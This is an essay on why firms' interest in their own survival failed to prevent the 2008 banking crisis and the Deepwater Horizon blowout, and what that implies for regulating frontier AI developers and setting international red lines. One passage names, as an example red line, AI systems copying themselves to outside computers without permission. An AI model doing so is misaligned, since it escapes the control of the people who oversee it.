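# Industries whose interest in survival did not prevent their own disasters, and what they imply for AI developers

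## The claim that a firm will avoid a disaster that could destroy it

A company in a dangerous business has its own reasons to prevent a disaster, because a bad enough accident can bankrupt it and ruin or kill the people who run it. Some officials and executives have relied on this survival interest in place of outside rules. The record gives some reason to doubt that approach. Large banks in 2008, BP at the Macondo oil well, Boeing with the 737 MAX and the operators of several nuclear plants all had a survival interest and still produced disasters.

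People now make the same argument about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If these companies will avoid catastrophe on their own, governments have little reason to negotiate international bans on what AI systems may do. The argument is older than the AI industry, and its best-known test came in finance.

### Greenspan and the lenders

Alan Greenspan led the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for eighteen and a half years, until January 2006. On 23 October 2008, the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he testified to a committee of the House of Representatives about what had gone wrong. Greenspan (2008), in *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*, wrote that those who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders' equity (the value left to a firm's owners after its debts), "myself especially",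 were "in a state of shocked disbelief". He had expected banks to protect their equity by monitoring the firms they lent to and traded with, since a bank loses its own money when such a firm fails. He called this monitoring "counterparty surveillance" and regarded it as a central pillar of the financial markets.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), the official hearing record, records the exchange that followed. Henry Waxman, the chairman, read Greenspan some of his earlier statements. In 1994 Greenspan had told Congress that nothing about federal regulation made it superior to market regulation. Earlier in 2008 he had written that bank loan officers knew far more than bank regulators about the risks of the firms they dealt with. Waxman asked whether he had been wrong. "Partially," Greenspan answered. He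 then said, "I made a mistake in presuming that the self-interest of organizations", banks in particular, made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. A few minutes later he said that he had "found a flaw" in his model of how the world works, though he did not know how significant or permanent it was.

Greenspan's concession was narrower than it sounds. He still thought that most markets for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or price) worked well, except the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. He also told the committee that regulators fail for much the same reason as firms, because both have to forecast and even an exceptionally good forecaster is right only 60 percent of the time. His main remedy was to make companies that package mortgages into securities keep a meaningful part of what they issue. This was the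 only specific regulation he proposed, according to *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008), a New York Times report on the hearing. The rule is meant to correct the seller's incentives by making it share the losses, and it still leaves lending decisions to the lender.

John Snow, Treasury Secretary from 2003 to 2006, testified beside Greenspan and gave another argument for the claim. The two had once signed a letter opposing regulation of energy derivatives, arguing that the wrong kind of rule could undermine private surveillance. Asked about the letter, Snow said that traders may take a government rule as a seal of approval and stop checking one another. If he is right, outside rules can do harm by weakening the vigilance that had been protecting the market.

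Such beliefs affect policy well before anyone tests them. A 1994 law gave the Federal Reserve broad power to prohibit deceptive mortgage lending, yet during the housing boom, according to Andrews, fewer than 1 percent of mortgages came under its restrictions. Waxman blamed ideology, but Greenspan replied that he had doubted whether intervention would succeed and had expected a subcommittee of the Federal Reserve's board to make recommendations if the problem was serious enough.

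### Trump and the AI developers

Eighteen years later, President Donald Trump made the same claim about AI companies at the White House. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of several of these companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters afterwards, adding that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) quotes him more bluntly: "They're going to police themselves." A German report, inSüdthüringen's *Trump*, includes a further sentence from him, roughly "They will not allow that" in English, and interprets him as counting on the companies' economic interest for sufficient protection.

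This is self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Trump's reason for trusting it is close to the one Greenspan gave up. But Trump also says, in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that the country "automatically" has regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI.

The executives' own versions varied. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "Safety is how trust is earned", which Basu (2026) called the day's credo in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That is a milder argument, because it is about losing customers, and a firm can lose many customers and still survive. Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed, said that the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework, which he thought much better than grading only their own. This implies that a firm may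 be a poor judge of itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed and called the accord only "a start".

The claim is stronger for AI developers than for banks in one respect. A banker can leave a failed bank with savings and health intact. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the worst of those risks came about, the executives would die with everyone else.

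### Four conditions

The strongest version of the claim is that the people inside a firm know its work better than any inspector, and that they lose everything if they get it wrong, so no ordinary profit can tempt them into a fatal risk. Outside rules, on this view, may make them less attentive. The claim allows for accidents. It requires only that the firm take as much care as a well-informed regulator would demand, so that the regulator adds nothing.

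Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by p. If the disaster would cost the firm L, a purely self-interested firm buys the precaution when p × L is greater than c. If the disaster would cost society as a whole H, the precaution is worth buying for society when p × H is greater than c. The firm's choice reliably matches the best choice for society only under four conditions.

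**The firm sees the danger.** Its managers have to estimate p, the chance of disaster, correctly, which is difficult for tail risks. A tail risk is the chance of a rare event with very large losses, such as a house fire. Most owners never have a fire, but a single one can destroy nearly everything they own. An owner who has gone thirty years without one still knows little about whether the wiring is sound. Greenspan told the committee that banks had fed their risk models data from only the previous two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that data from periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. He had made a similar mistake himself. Under questioning, he said he had not forecast a significant fall in house prices because there had never been one. Economists use the term "disaster myopia" for the tendency to treat a rare disaster as less likely the longer it has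 not happened.

**The claim assumes that the people who decide bear the loss.** When someone else will bear part of it, people take less care, which is known as moral hazard. A driver with full insurance on a rented car will squeeze it into a parking space he would never try with his own. In Greenspan's account, mortgage lenders before 2008 believed they could sell their loans on so quickly that their shareholders' capital was never at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans' quality. According to Snow, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could borrow at close to the government's own rates because investors expected the government to rescue them, and they used the money to buy more and more debt.

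Even within a single firm, the loss can also fall on people other than those responsible for it. Representative Mark Souder complained at the hearing about arrangements under which managers gain whether they succeed or fail. A firm has no interest in survival apart from the interests of the people who make its decisions, so what matters is how much each of them stands to lose, and when.

**The firm's loss is large enough compared with the whole harm.** External harm is the part of a disaster's cost that falls on people other than the firm that caused it. Suppose a disaster would cost the firm 2 billion dollars and everyone together, including the firm, 20 billion. A precaution that costs 50 million would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 20 million to the firm and 200 million to everyone together. The firm does not buy the precaution, even though its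 managers see the danger and bear the firm's whole loss.

Greenspan told the committee that the markets had already punished the people responsible for the crisis. Representative Dennis Kucinich of Ohio replied that his constituents were the ones being punished, since they were losing their homes. The gap between what a firm loses and the harm it causes others widens with the size of the disaster, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a firm that could not pay for all the harm it causes judgment-proof. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars. Losing that much would be enormous for shareholders but small compared with a catastrophe for humanity. Similarly, an executive may value his own life above any sum of money, but it is one life among billions. If he would accept a small risk of his own death for a great reward,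 he will accept that risk on everyone's behalf if he builds the system.

**Being careful does not make the firm fall behind its rivals.** Competitive pressure is the loss of sales, time or position that a firm expects if it is more careful than its competitors. A taxi driver who keeps to the speed limit loses fares to drivers who break it, so he may speed too, even if he sincerely wishes that everyone would slow down. In the arithmetic above, this pressure raises c for the firm without raising it much for society, because the sales that a careful firm loses mostly go to someone else. Greenspan said that pressure on lenders to supply more "paper", meaning mortgages for others to package and sell, collapsed lending standards from 2005 onwards. A later version of the AP story on the White House accord quotes a critic, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He blamed "race dynamics"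 for AI developers making unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". His complaint combines the third and fourth conditions, which are easier to judge separately, because a monopolist under no competitive pressure could still ignore external harm, and a firm that would bear the whole loss could still cut corners to keep up.

Each of the later cases tests one or more of these conditions. The banks, BP, Boeing and the nuclear operators at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were organisations of many people, in which the people who made a decision were often not the ones who suffered its consequences. The Titan submersible is unusual because its operator's chief executive was on board when it was lost. It is likely the clearest test history will offer of what happens when the person in charge risks his own life.

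### What follows for red lines

A red line is a prohibition that applies no matter how careful someone promises to be, like a petrol station's ban on smoking at the pumps. An international red line for AI would be a prohibition that states agree to place on a specific behaviour or use, such as systems copying themselves to outside computers without permission.

Suppose that all four conditions hold for every frontier developer, and that a red line forbids an act that could destroy the developer that commits it. No developer would then commit the act, even without a treaty, so the red line would be redundant and the years diplomats spent on wording, inspections and penalties would be wasted. On a weaker version of the inference, states may still have to settle where the line is, because developers could disagree in good faith about which experiment would be fatal. Each developer would then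 keep to the agreed line for its own sake, much as drivers keep to the agreed side of the road when no police are present, so the line would be self-enforcing and need no inspectors.

The fourth condition is especially important. If developers see the danger and would suffer its full consequences, but caution would lose them their place, each may want to stop but not dare to stop first. An agreement could then let them stop together. Whether it would also enforce itself depends on what a developer could gain by breaking it while the others kept to it. If it would gain nothing, a credible assurance that the others have stopped may be enough. If it would gain a decisive lead, someone has to check that every developer is complying.

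The inference also applies only to disasters that would harm the developer. A company can sell a government tools for watching its citizens without being harmed itself, so its interest in survival is no reason to think a red line against that use is unnecessary. For disasters that would harm the developer, the four conditions must hold for every developer in every country, because a single developer that fails to meet one of them could cause the catastrophe the red line was meant to prevent.

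## Banks and the financial crisis of 2008

Before 2008, large financial firms argued that they didn't need steady supervision because their instinct for self-preservation would keep them from taking fatal risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, recorded this argument in its 2011 report and concluded that too many of the firms had still acted recklessly. Only the six commissioners chosen by Democrats endorsed the report, so its conclusions about blame remain in dispute. Its figures for what the firms owned are less controversial, and they show that banks that earned money by selling mortgage risk to others kept an enormous amount of it.

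### How the banks kept the risk they meant to sell

In 2005, a mortgage lender could sell its loans soon after making them. The buyer, often an investment bank, pooled thousands of loans and sold investors claims on the homeowners' monthly payments. The bank divided these claims into tranches, which were paid in order from top to bottom. The bottom tranche took the first losses and earned the highest interest, while the top tranche lost money only if losses wiped out all the tranches below it.

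Rating agencies, which grade how likely a debt is to be repaid, gave the top tranches their best grade, triple-A. The lower tranches, with grades such as BBB, were harder to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, the banks solved this by building a new security to buy them, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference. The CDO pooled the low-grade tranches of many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new tranches, most of which the agencies rated triple-A.

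The high ratings depended on the agencies' belief that if one mortgage security went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. For comparison, an investor might hold a bundle of 100 ground-floor flats, each with a 10 percent chance of flooding in a given year, and lose money only if more than 30 of them flood. The chance of that is less than one in a million if every flat stands on a different river, but about one in ten if they all stand on the same river. Borrowers defaulted in large numbers in every region where risky mortgages were common, and the securities failed together.

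Few of the people involved had a reason to check the assumption. The managers, underwriters, rating agencies and insurers of CDOs all earned fees based on volume. Chris Ricciardi, who had run the CDO desk at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, told the Commission that he did not track how his CDOs performed after underwriting them. His counterpart at Deutsche Bank said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models used the right assumptions. A manager who chose securities for CDOs said he had relied on the ratings.

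The banks themselves could have escaped harm if they had not kept the safest tranches of the CDOs. These "super-senior" tranches had the first claim on a CDO's income, ahead even of the ordinary triple-A tranches. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS often held them with little or no capital (shareholders' money set aside for losses) behind them. Most of Citigroup's CDO losses came from its super-seniors. Maheras (2010), a former co-head of the bank's capital markets business, testified that everyone at the bank and most people in the industry had believed these tranches were among the safest instruments in the markets.

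Citigroup had a second, less visible exposure. It had sold some CDO tranches with a guarantee, called a liquidity put, that let investors sell them back at full price. Citigroup had received cash for these tranches, but it would still bear the loss if they became worthless. In *Did Anyone Other Than Citigroup Have Liquidity Puts?*, Salmon (2007) wrote that Citigroup had told the world, and fooled itself into believing, that it had sold billions of dollars of CDOs, when the guarantees had made the sales more like loans.

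On 15 October 2007 Citigroup told the public that its exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, was 13 billion dollars. Its board and its audit and risk committee saw a figure of 55 billion. In a letter to a lawyer for the bank, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) asked for an explanation and divided the 55 billion into the 13 billion already disclosed, 16 billion of super-senior debt and 27 billion of liquidity puts and similar guarantees (the parts add up to 56, presumably because of rounding). About three-quarters of the exposure was therefore in holdings the bank had regarded as safe. HousingWire put the eventual loss on super-senior debt at 30 billion dollars. City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn* gives a higher figure, apparently for a wider class of complex debt.

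Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive from 2003 to 2007, said he had not known about the bank's build-up of mortgage securities. He testified that if someone had told him the bank was putting 40 billion dollars of triple-A, "zero risk paper" on a balance sheet of 2 trillion, it "would not in any way have excited my attention" (HousingWire quotes the transcript). The co-head of the investment bank said he had spent "a small fraction of 1%" of his time on these securities. There had been at least one warning. Richard Bowen, another senior figure at Citigroup, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had alerted the bank's risk team to its exposure to bad loans as early as 2006.

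The insurance company AIG had taken on the same risk by selling credit default swaps on CDO tranches, which covered investors' losses in return for a regular premium. This was much like home insurance, except that the insured losses could all happen at once. AIG's swaps and similar contracts on mortgage securities came to 79 billion dollars, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that its senior managers did not know the contracts' terms or risks. AIG had not been required to set aside capital to cover them. When it could not meet its obligations, the government committed more than 180 billion dollars because it feared that AIG's collapse would bring down other companies.

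AIG began to slow this business in the spring of 2006, around the time house prices peaked. The banks kept more of the risk of their own deals and went on producing CDOs into 2007, though they could have taken AIG's retreat as a signal to stop. Gary Gorton, the Yale professor who had designed AIG's model for these contracts, told the Commission that this "just seemed kind of odd" given what he and his colleagues had concluded.

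The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had almost no room for error. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, so a fall of about 3 percent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. It was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, so it could fail within a day if its lenders refused to renew their loans. Lehman held $111 billion of property and property loans, more than four times its equity. A 25 percent fall in the value of those holdings alone would have bankrupted it.

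The most a bank could lose was also much smaller than the harm to everyone else. When the Commission finished its report, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes, and households had lost nearly 11 trillion dollars of wealth. No single bank caused all of that, but Bear Stearns had only 11.8 billion dollars to lose. Much of the evidence suggests that the banks did not even understand the danger to themselves.

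### How a rare disaster drops out of sight

*Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) described the pattern more than twenty years before the 2008 crisis. It examined why banks had lent so heavily to countries that then could not repay. After the debt crisis of 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks each disclosed loans to five troubled countries that together exceeded the bank's equity. The paper attributed the banks' exposure to such shocks, meaning very rare events with very large potential effects, partly to disaster myopia.

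Their explanation starts with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example. Just after a crash, everyone can picture another one, and bankers may even overestimate the danger. As the years go by, the people who lived through it retire and the perceived probability falls. The true probability may be rising meanwhile, because banks that feel safer borrow and lend more. By the lending boom of the 1970s, forty years had passed since the country defaults of the 1930s, and it was easy to argue that the world economy had changed too much for the old experience to matter.

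Once the perceived probability of an event falls to some critically low level, managers treat it as zero because their attention is limited. Guttentag and Herring called this the threshold heuristic. It is sensible for most purposes, since nobody could plan for every one-in-a-thousand misfortune. But rounding one in a thousand down to zero removes the reason to hold any reserve against the event or to find out more about it. Prince's answer about the $40 billion comes close to describing this rule, since the triple-A rating put the risk below the level that a chief executive examines.

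Careful statistics would not necessarily have helped the banks. Guttentag and Herring noted that when shocks are very far apart, a forecaster who correctly updates his estimate of the risk after each quiet year will eventually lower it to almost nothing. Someone estimating floods can consult several centuries of records for the same plain, but the economy changes between crashes, so old records are less useful for estimating the risk of a new one.

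Competition puts banks that remember the danger of rare shocks at a disadvantage. Suppose a shock has a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year and would destroy half the value of a class of loans. A prudent bank has to charge an extra percentage point of interest to build up a reserve. A bank that has forgotten the danger charges nothing extra, so borrowers go there instead. The shock may not come for thirty years, and until it does, the bank that forgot will look better managed. Guttentag and Herring concluded that competition may drive prudent institutions out of the market, contrary to the usual view that markets weed out people who make mistakes.

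Banks had plenty of earlier examples to learn from. Of some 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments before the slump, but by 1937, 84 percent of the bonds were in some degree of default. The Medici are an even better example. They knew that Edward III of England had ruined the three leading banks of Florence by defaulting, so they wrote strict bans on lending to rulers into the founding agreements of their own branches. They then made exceptions when the profits looked large enough and became heavily involved with Edward IV and Charles the Bold, and the defaults that followed helped bring down the bank.

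Bankers in the 1970s tried to protect themselves by lending for short periods, expecting to withdraw when trouble appeared. This can work for a bank that notices the trouble first, but not for all of them, because the borrower cannot repay everyone at once. Bear Stearns's overnight lenders were relying on the same plan.

In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, applied the theory to the new crisis. A stress test calculates what a bank would lose if conditions turned bad. Haldane argued that the tests failed because banks had based their bad scenarios on a decade of calm conditions. According to *The 2007-2008 financial crisis* (Cornand and Gimet, 2011), he argued that banks had fed their models huge amounts of detailed data from 1998 to 2007, which made the results look very precise. British records, some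 going back to the seventeenth century, showed no other period so calm.

He measured the error by calculating what insurance against a fall in British share prices would have cost if sellers had priced it using data from that decade alone. Insurance against any fall below the current price would have been about 45 percent too cheap, and insurance against a fall of more than half would have been nearly 90 percent too cheap. The models were least accurate for the tail risks that can destroy a bank.

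Citigroup tested itself constantly and still missed the danger. Barnes (2010), one of its risk officers, testified that the bank ran stress tests by division, by trading desk and by individual market factor. It valued its super-senior tranches by comparing them with similar triple-A tranches that had recently been priced. This method works well unless the similar tranches are all overpriced too, in which case the comparison makes an inflated valuation look correct.

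Disaster myopia concerns rare events, but a fall in house prices after a long boom is not so unusual. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) models how investors overlook losses that are fairly likely. In the model, an investor considers a debt that will either pay in full or make a loss, and he receives a series of good or bad reports. He is right to think full payment more likely after each good report, but he focuses too much on whichever outcome the recent news resembles and reduces the weight he gives the other by some factor.

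Suppose an investor starts with a 20 percent estimate of the chance of loss, gives that estimate the same weight as one report, and then receives three good reports. Correct updating lowers the chance of loss to 0.2 ÷ 4, or 5 percent. If he also cuts the odds of loss to a tenth because loss seems less typical after good news, he perceives a chance of about 0.5 percent. An investor who refuses any debt with more than a 1 percent chance of loss would turn this debt down after updating correctly, but the distortion would lead him to buy it despite the 5 percent risk.

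The same habit of giving too little weight to less typical outcomes explains why the warnings of 2007 had so little effect. In the model's extreme case, an investor who ignores the less typical outcome altogether is certain that he will get his money back if he sees one bad report for every twenty good ones, but certain that he will not if he sees one for every ten. Gennaioli and colleagues point out that investors shrugged off the collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 but panicked after Lehman's in September. The model is deliberately simple and does not itself prove that investors think this way, but the economists cite separate research finding that investors in mortgage securities had not considered a fall in house prices as large as the one that came.

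Cornand and Gimet tried to test disaster myopia directly, with data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They could not observe what bankers believed, so they measured how much risk banks took, using the ratio of a bank's liquid assets (those it can quickly turn into cash) to its liabilities other than short-term funding. They then estimated how much each year's risk-taking depended on that of earlier years, controlling for economic growth, interest rates, house prices and the bank's own finances. They found that risk-taking in one year tended to increase risk-taking in the next. It rose from the middle of the decade until 2007, then fell sharply, and was higher when markets were calm and house prices were rising. Cornand and Gimet concluded that the banks were disaster-myopic.

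The pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Their ratio rises when a bank has less long-term funding, which makes it more fragile, but also when it holds more liquid assets, which normally makes it safer. More importantly, bankers who saw the danger clearly but were paid to ignore it would also have taken more risk in the good years. Guttentag and Herring had warned that nobody could prove disaster myopia even after a crash, because nobody can tell from a single disaster how probable it was beforehand.

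Supervisors missed much of the danger too. Haldane thought that the stress tests the authorities required had also relied too heavily on the calm decade. In the summer of 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary both assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. The Commission found that regulators had ample power in many areas but did not use it, and that they kept rating firms as safe and sound, often until just before the firms collapsed. These failures are a fair objection to any rule that depends on an official's forecast. They are a weaker objection to a limit fixed in advance, such as a minimum level of capital, because a bank can meet it without anyone predicting the next crash.

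### Dancing while the music plays

In July 2007, a few weeks after two of Bear Stearns's hedge funds had collapsed, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the supply of easy money ran out, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He added that Citigroup was still dancing. The remark shows that a chief executive could expect a boom to end and still feel unable to leave it. It does not show that he knew what was in the bank's CDOs, because he was talking about loans for company takeovers rather than mortgages.

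A bank that stopped making such loans in 2007 would have lost fees at once and might have lost the bankers who earned them. Its rivals would have taken the business, and the boom would have gone on. Prince could have given in to this competitive pressure without being mistaken about anything. He may also have hoped to stop in time, as any bank could plan to do, but the banks could not all get out at once.

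In the 1990s, bond insurers analysed mortgage securities before guaranteeing them, and well-informed investors such as insurance companies bought them. Then CDO managers, whose income grew with the size of their portfolios, began paying high prices for the BBB tranches. The traditional investors could not match those prices, and the bond insurers "just backed away", according to a ratings analyst whom the Commission interviewed. The careful buyers left the market without lowering their standards, and the analyst said that those who remained were mostly experts in derivatives, not in mortgages or property.

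Guttentag and Herring had found signs of the same process in international lending. In a 1982 survey, 70 percent of responding banks said that aggressive pricing by lenders entering new markets was a very important reason for shrinking profit margins. When margins shrink, a bank can maintain its return on capital for a time by holding less capital against each loan. As its rivals do the same, the lower level of capital becomes normal, and a bank that kept to the old level would look inefficient to its shareholders.

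We cannot tell from this how many bankers knew they were taking a dangerous risk. Better incentives might have stopped those who knew, but a larger personal stake would only have increased the losses of those who did not.

### Bad incentives or mistaken beliefs

One explanation is that bankers gambled knowingly, because they would keep the winnings and other people would pay for most of the losses. Expected rescues are part of this explanation, since a bank can borrow cheaply if lenders think it is too big to fail, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. Guttentag and Herring added that banks that expect a rescue do best to take the same risks as their rivals, because a government that might let one reckless bank fail can hardly let all of them fail at once.

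Governments did rescue some banks. Between September 2008 and January 2009, the American authorities approved exceptional aid for three individual banks, Citigroup, Wachovia and Bank of America, according to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. For Citigroup, the Federal Reserve agreed on 23 November 2008 to provide last-resort financing for a pool of assets, according to its *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*. But a rescue in 2008 does not prove that bankers were counting on one in 2005. Lehman was not rescued, and Prince had lost his job at Citigroup a year before the government saved it.

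Some more direct evidence comes from Haldane, who recalled a meeting before the crisis at which a banker explained why banks did not test themselves against really severe shocks. The banker said that in such a shock the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway, so nobody had a reason to do the work. This anecdote is revealing, but it is only one anecdote. If the hope of rescue were driving the largest banks, they should have taken the most risk, but in Cornand and Gimet's data, banks with higher net income, the measure of size, took less. Net income is a rough measure of size, however, and the doubts about their measure of risk apply here too.

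The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman came out ahead financially even though their firms collapsed. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at each firm received in cash bonuses and from selling shares between 2000 and 2008, which was about 1.4 billion dollars at Bear Stearns and about 1 billion at Lehman. At both firms this was well above the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of the period, so they gained overall even though their remaining shares became nearly worthless. After the collapse, many people had wrongly assumed that the executives were ruined along with their firms, and concluded that pay could not have tempted them into excessive risk.

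The sample is only two firms, chosen because they failed, so it cannot show that pay caused the failures. Bebchuk and his colleagues claimed only that one could not rule out pay as a cause by saying the executives had lost everything. This still weakens the simple argument that an interest in survival prevents disaster, because executives can stay rich after their firm is destroyed, and those who can take money out every year have less to fear from its collapse.

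Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared the 2006 shareholdings and pay of chief executives at just under a hundred large American banks with the banks' performance in the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did no better than others, and there was some evidence that they did worse, which suggests that poor incentives were not the main cause. Banks that paid large cash bonuses or granted large share options did not do worse either. The chief executives had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered very large losses when it came.

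These findings are compatible with the ones from Bear Stearns and Lehman, though they seem to contradict them. Suppose a hypothetical executive owned shares worth 100 million dollars in 2000. Over the next eight years he took out 150 million in bonuses and share sales, and in 2007 he still held shares worth 200 million, which then fell to zero. He lost 200 million dollars in the crash but was still 50 million better off than in 2000. His loss suggests that he did not see the crash coming, since he could have sold the shares, but he had already taken out enough money that this mistake did not ruin him.

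Chief executives may have been ignorant while the people who built the securities knew better. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*. They used public property records to trace the homes that about 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization bought and sold for themselves. The comparison groups were stock analysts and lawyers, who were also well paid but had no special knowledge of mortgages. Managers who knew that house prices were about to fall would have sold their homes, or at least put off buying bigger ones.

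They did neither. If anything, the securitization managers were more eager than the others to buy second homes and move to larger ones during the boom, and their own property investments did worse. A family may not want to leave its home because of a forecast, and a manager may have expected a fall without knowing when it would come. But these people were well placed to see the danger, and on the whole they didn't protect their own money when they could have.

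Together, the studies make it hard to believe that most bankers saw the crash coming and carried on because someone else would bear the losses. Too many of them had their own savings and houses at risk. Incentives may still be partly to blame, because they also affect what people bother to find out. Guttentag and Herring argued that bonuses for this year's results, frequent job changes and the hope of rescue all reduce the wish to investigate a disaster that may be decades away. A banker paid on volume can accept a CDO's rating and move on to the next deal without having to lie about the risk.

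Greenspan proposed making firms keep part of the mortgage securities they sell. This assumes that sellers who share the losses will examine the loans more carefully. That may be true if they keep the riskiest slice, which takes losses first and most often. But Citigroup already had about $43 billion of exposure to super-senior slices and guarantees, and it had not examined them carefully because it believed they were safe.

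## BP and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Unlike Citigroup's managers, who thought the assets behind the bank's worst losses were safe, BP's engineers never thought the Macondo well was safe. They were drilling it in deep water off Louisiana, and they spent its last weeks worrying about the fragile rock at the bottom. On the night of 20 April 2010 the well blew out, killing eleven men on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico before the well was capped on 15 July. The disaster surprised many analysts, according to MIT Sloan (2024), because BP publicly prided itself on its commitment to safety.

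### How the barriers failed

Oil and gas more than three miles below the sea surface are under enormous pressure. Drillers hold them back by filling the hole with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well, which is called a kick, but mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and leaks away. The mud cracked the rock at Macondo on 9 April, and BP's engineers decided to stop drilling 1,840 feet short of the planned depth, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

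BP had found oil by then, and it wanted to leave the well sealed until a smaller, cheaper rig could come to collect the oil. To do this, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is about 40 percent lighter, so cement had to hold back the oil instead. The contractor Halliburton pumped the cement down inside a long steel pipe so that it would turn at the bottom and rise into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Nobody could see whether it had sealed the gap, so the crew had to judge from pressures and volumes at the surface.

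Before removing the mud, the crew ran a negative pressure test to check whether the cement would hold without the mud's weight. They released the pressure in the well and closed the pipe. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure would have stayed at zero. Instead, it climbed back three times, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch, about forty times the pressure in a car tyre.

According to BP's two supervisors on the rig, a senior member of the drilling crew attributed the pressure reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a closed valve pressed down on it and raised the pressure below. The National Commission concluded that only a leak could have caused the reading. One of the supervisors had the crew repeat the test on a narrower pipe connected to the same well. Nothing flowed from it for thirty minutes, perhaps because a thick fluid had clogged it. The first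 pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch, but at 8 p.m. the supervisors declared the test a success.

The crew then began pumping in seawater. From about 9 p.m., the pressure rose when it should have fallen. It rose again when they stopped the pumps for six minutes to check the returning fluid for traces of oil, and nobody seems to have noticed. Mud burst onto the rig floor at about 9:40, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

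The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. The crew closed some of the valves, but gas had already risen past them. A pair of blades should then have cut through the drill pipe and sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found that the pipe had buckled inside the preventer, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well.

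### Nine decisions

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. Each had a less risky alternative, and at least seven of the decisions saved time.

| Decision | Safer alternative | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only six centralizers, which hold the pipe in the middle of the hole | Wait for more of the design BP trusted | Yes | BP on shore |
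| Pump the cement before the stability test was finished | Wait for the result or change the mix | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP, on shore |
| Not examine the cement with sound waves | Run the examination | Yes | BP on shore |
| Separate the mud from the seawater with an untried mixture of leftover fluids | Use a proven fluid | Yes | BP on shore |
| Remove the mud between the rig and the seabed before setting a second cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP on shore |
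| Set that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Set it higher up, or in mud | Unclear | BP on shore, with government approval |
| Add no other barrier | Install a mechanical plug | Yes | BP on shore |
| Accept the strange pressure readings | Investigate them | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypass the tanks used to measure returning fluid, and do other jobs at the same time | Keep measuring the fluid | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP, on the rig |

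The rig's rent was about $533,000 a day, according to the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) puts the full cost of operating the rig at more than $1 million a day.

Centralizers keep the pipe in the middle of the well. If the pipe is off-centre, cement flows up the wide side of the gap around it and can leave channels of mud on the narrow side. Halliburton's computer model suggested that six centralizers were too few, so a BP manager had fifteen more flown out. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, objected that they would take ten hours to install, which would have cost about $417,000 at a million dollars a day. He also objected on safety grounds, because he thought they were the type with loose collars that could slip off and jam the pipe on its way down.

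Another BP engineer thought the extra centralizers were worth having but gave in. He wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine". The email became notorious for that line, but the next sentence is more informative. In it, he said he would rather have to repair the cement than get the pipe stuck. He was comparing one delay with another and left out the possibility of an explosion.

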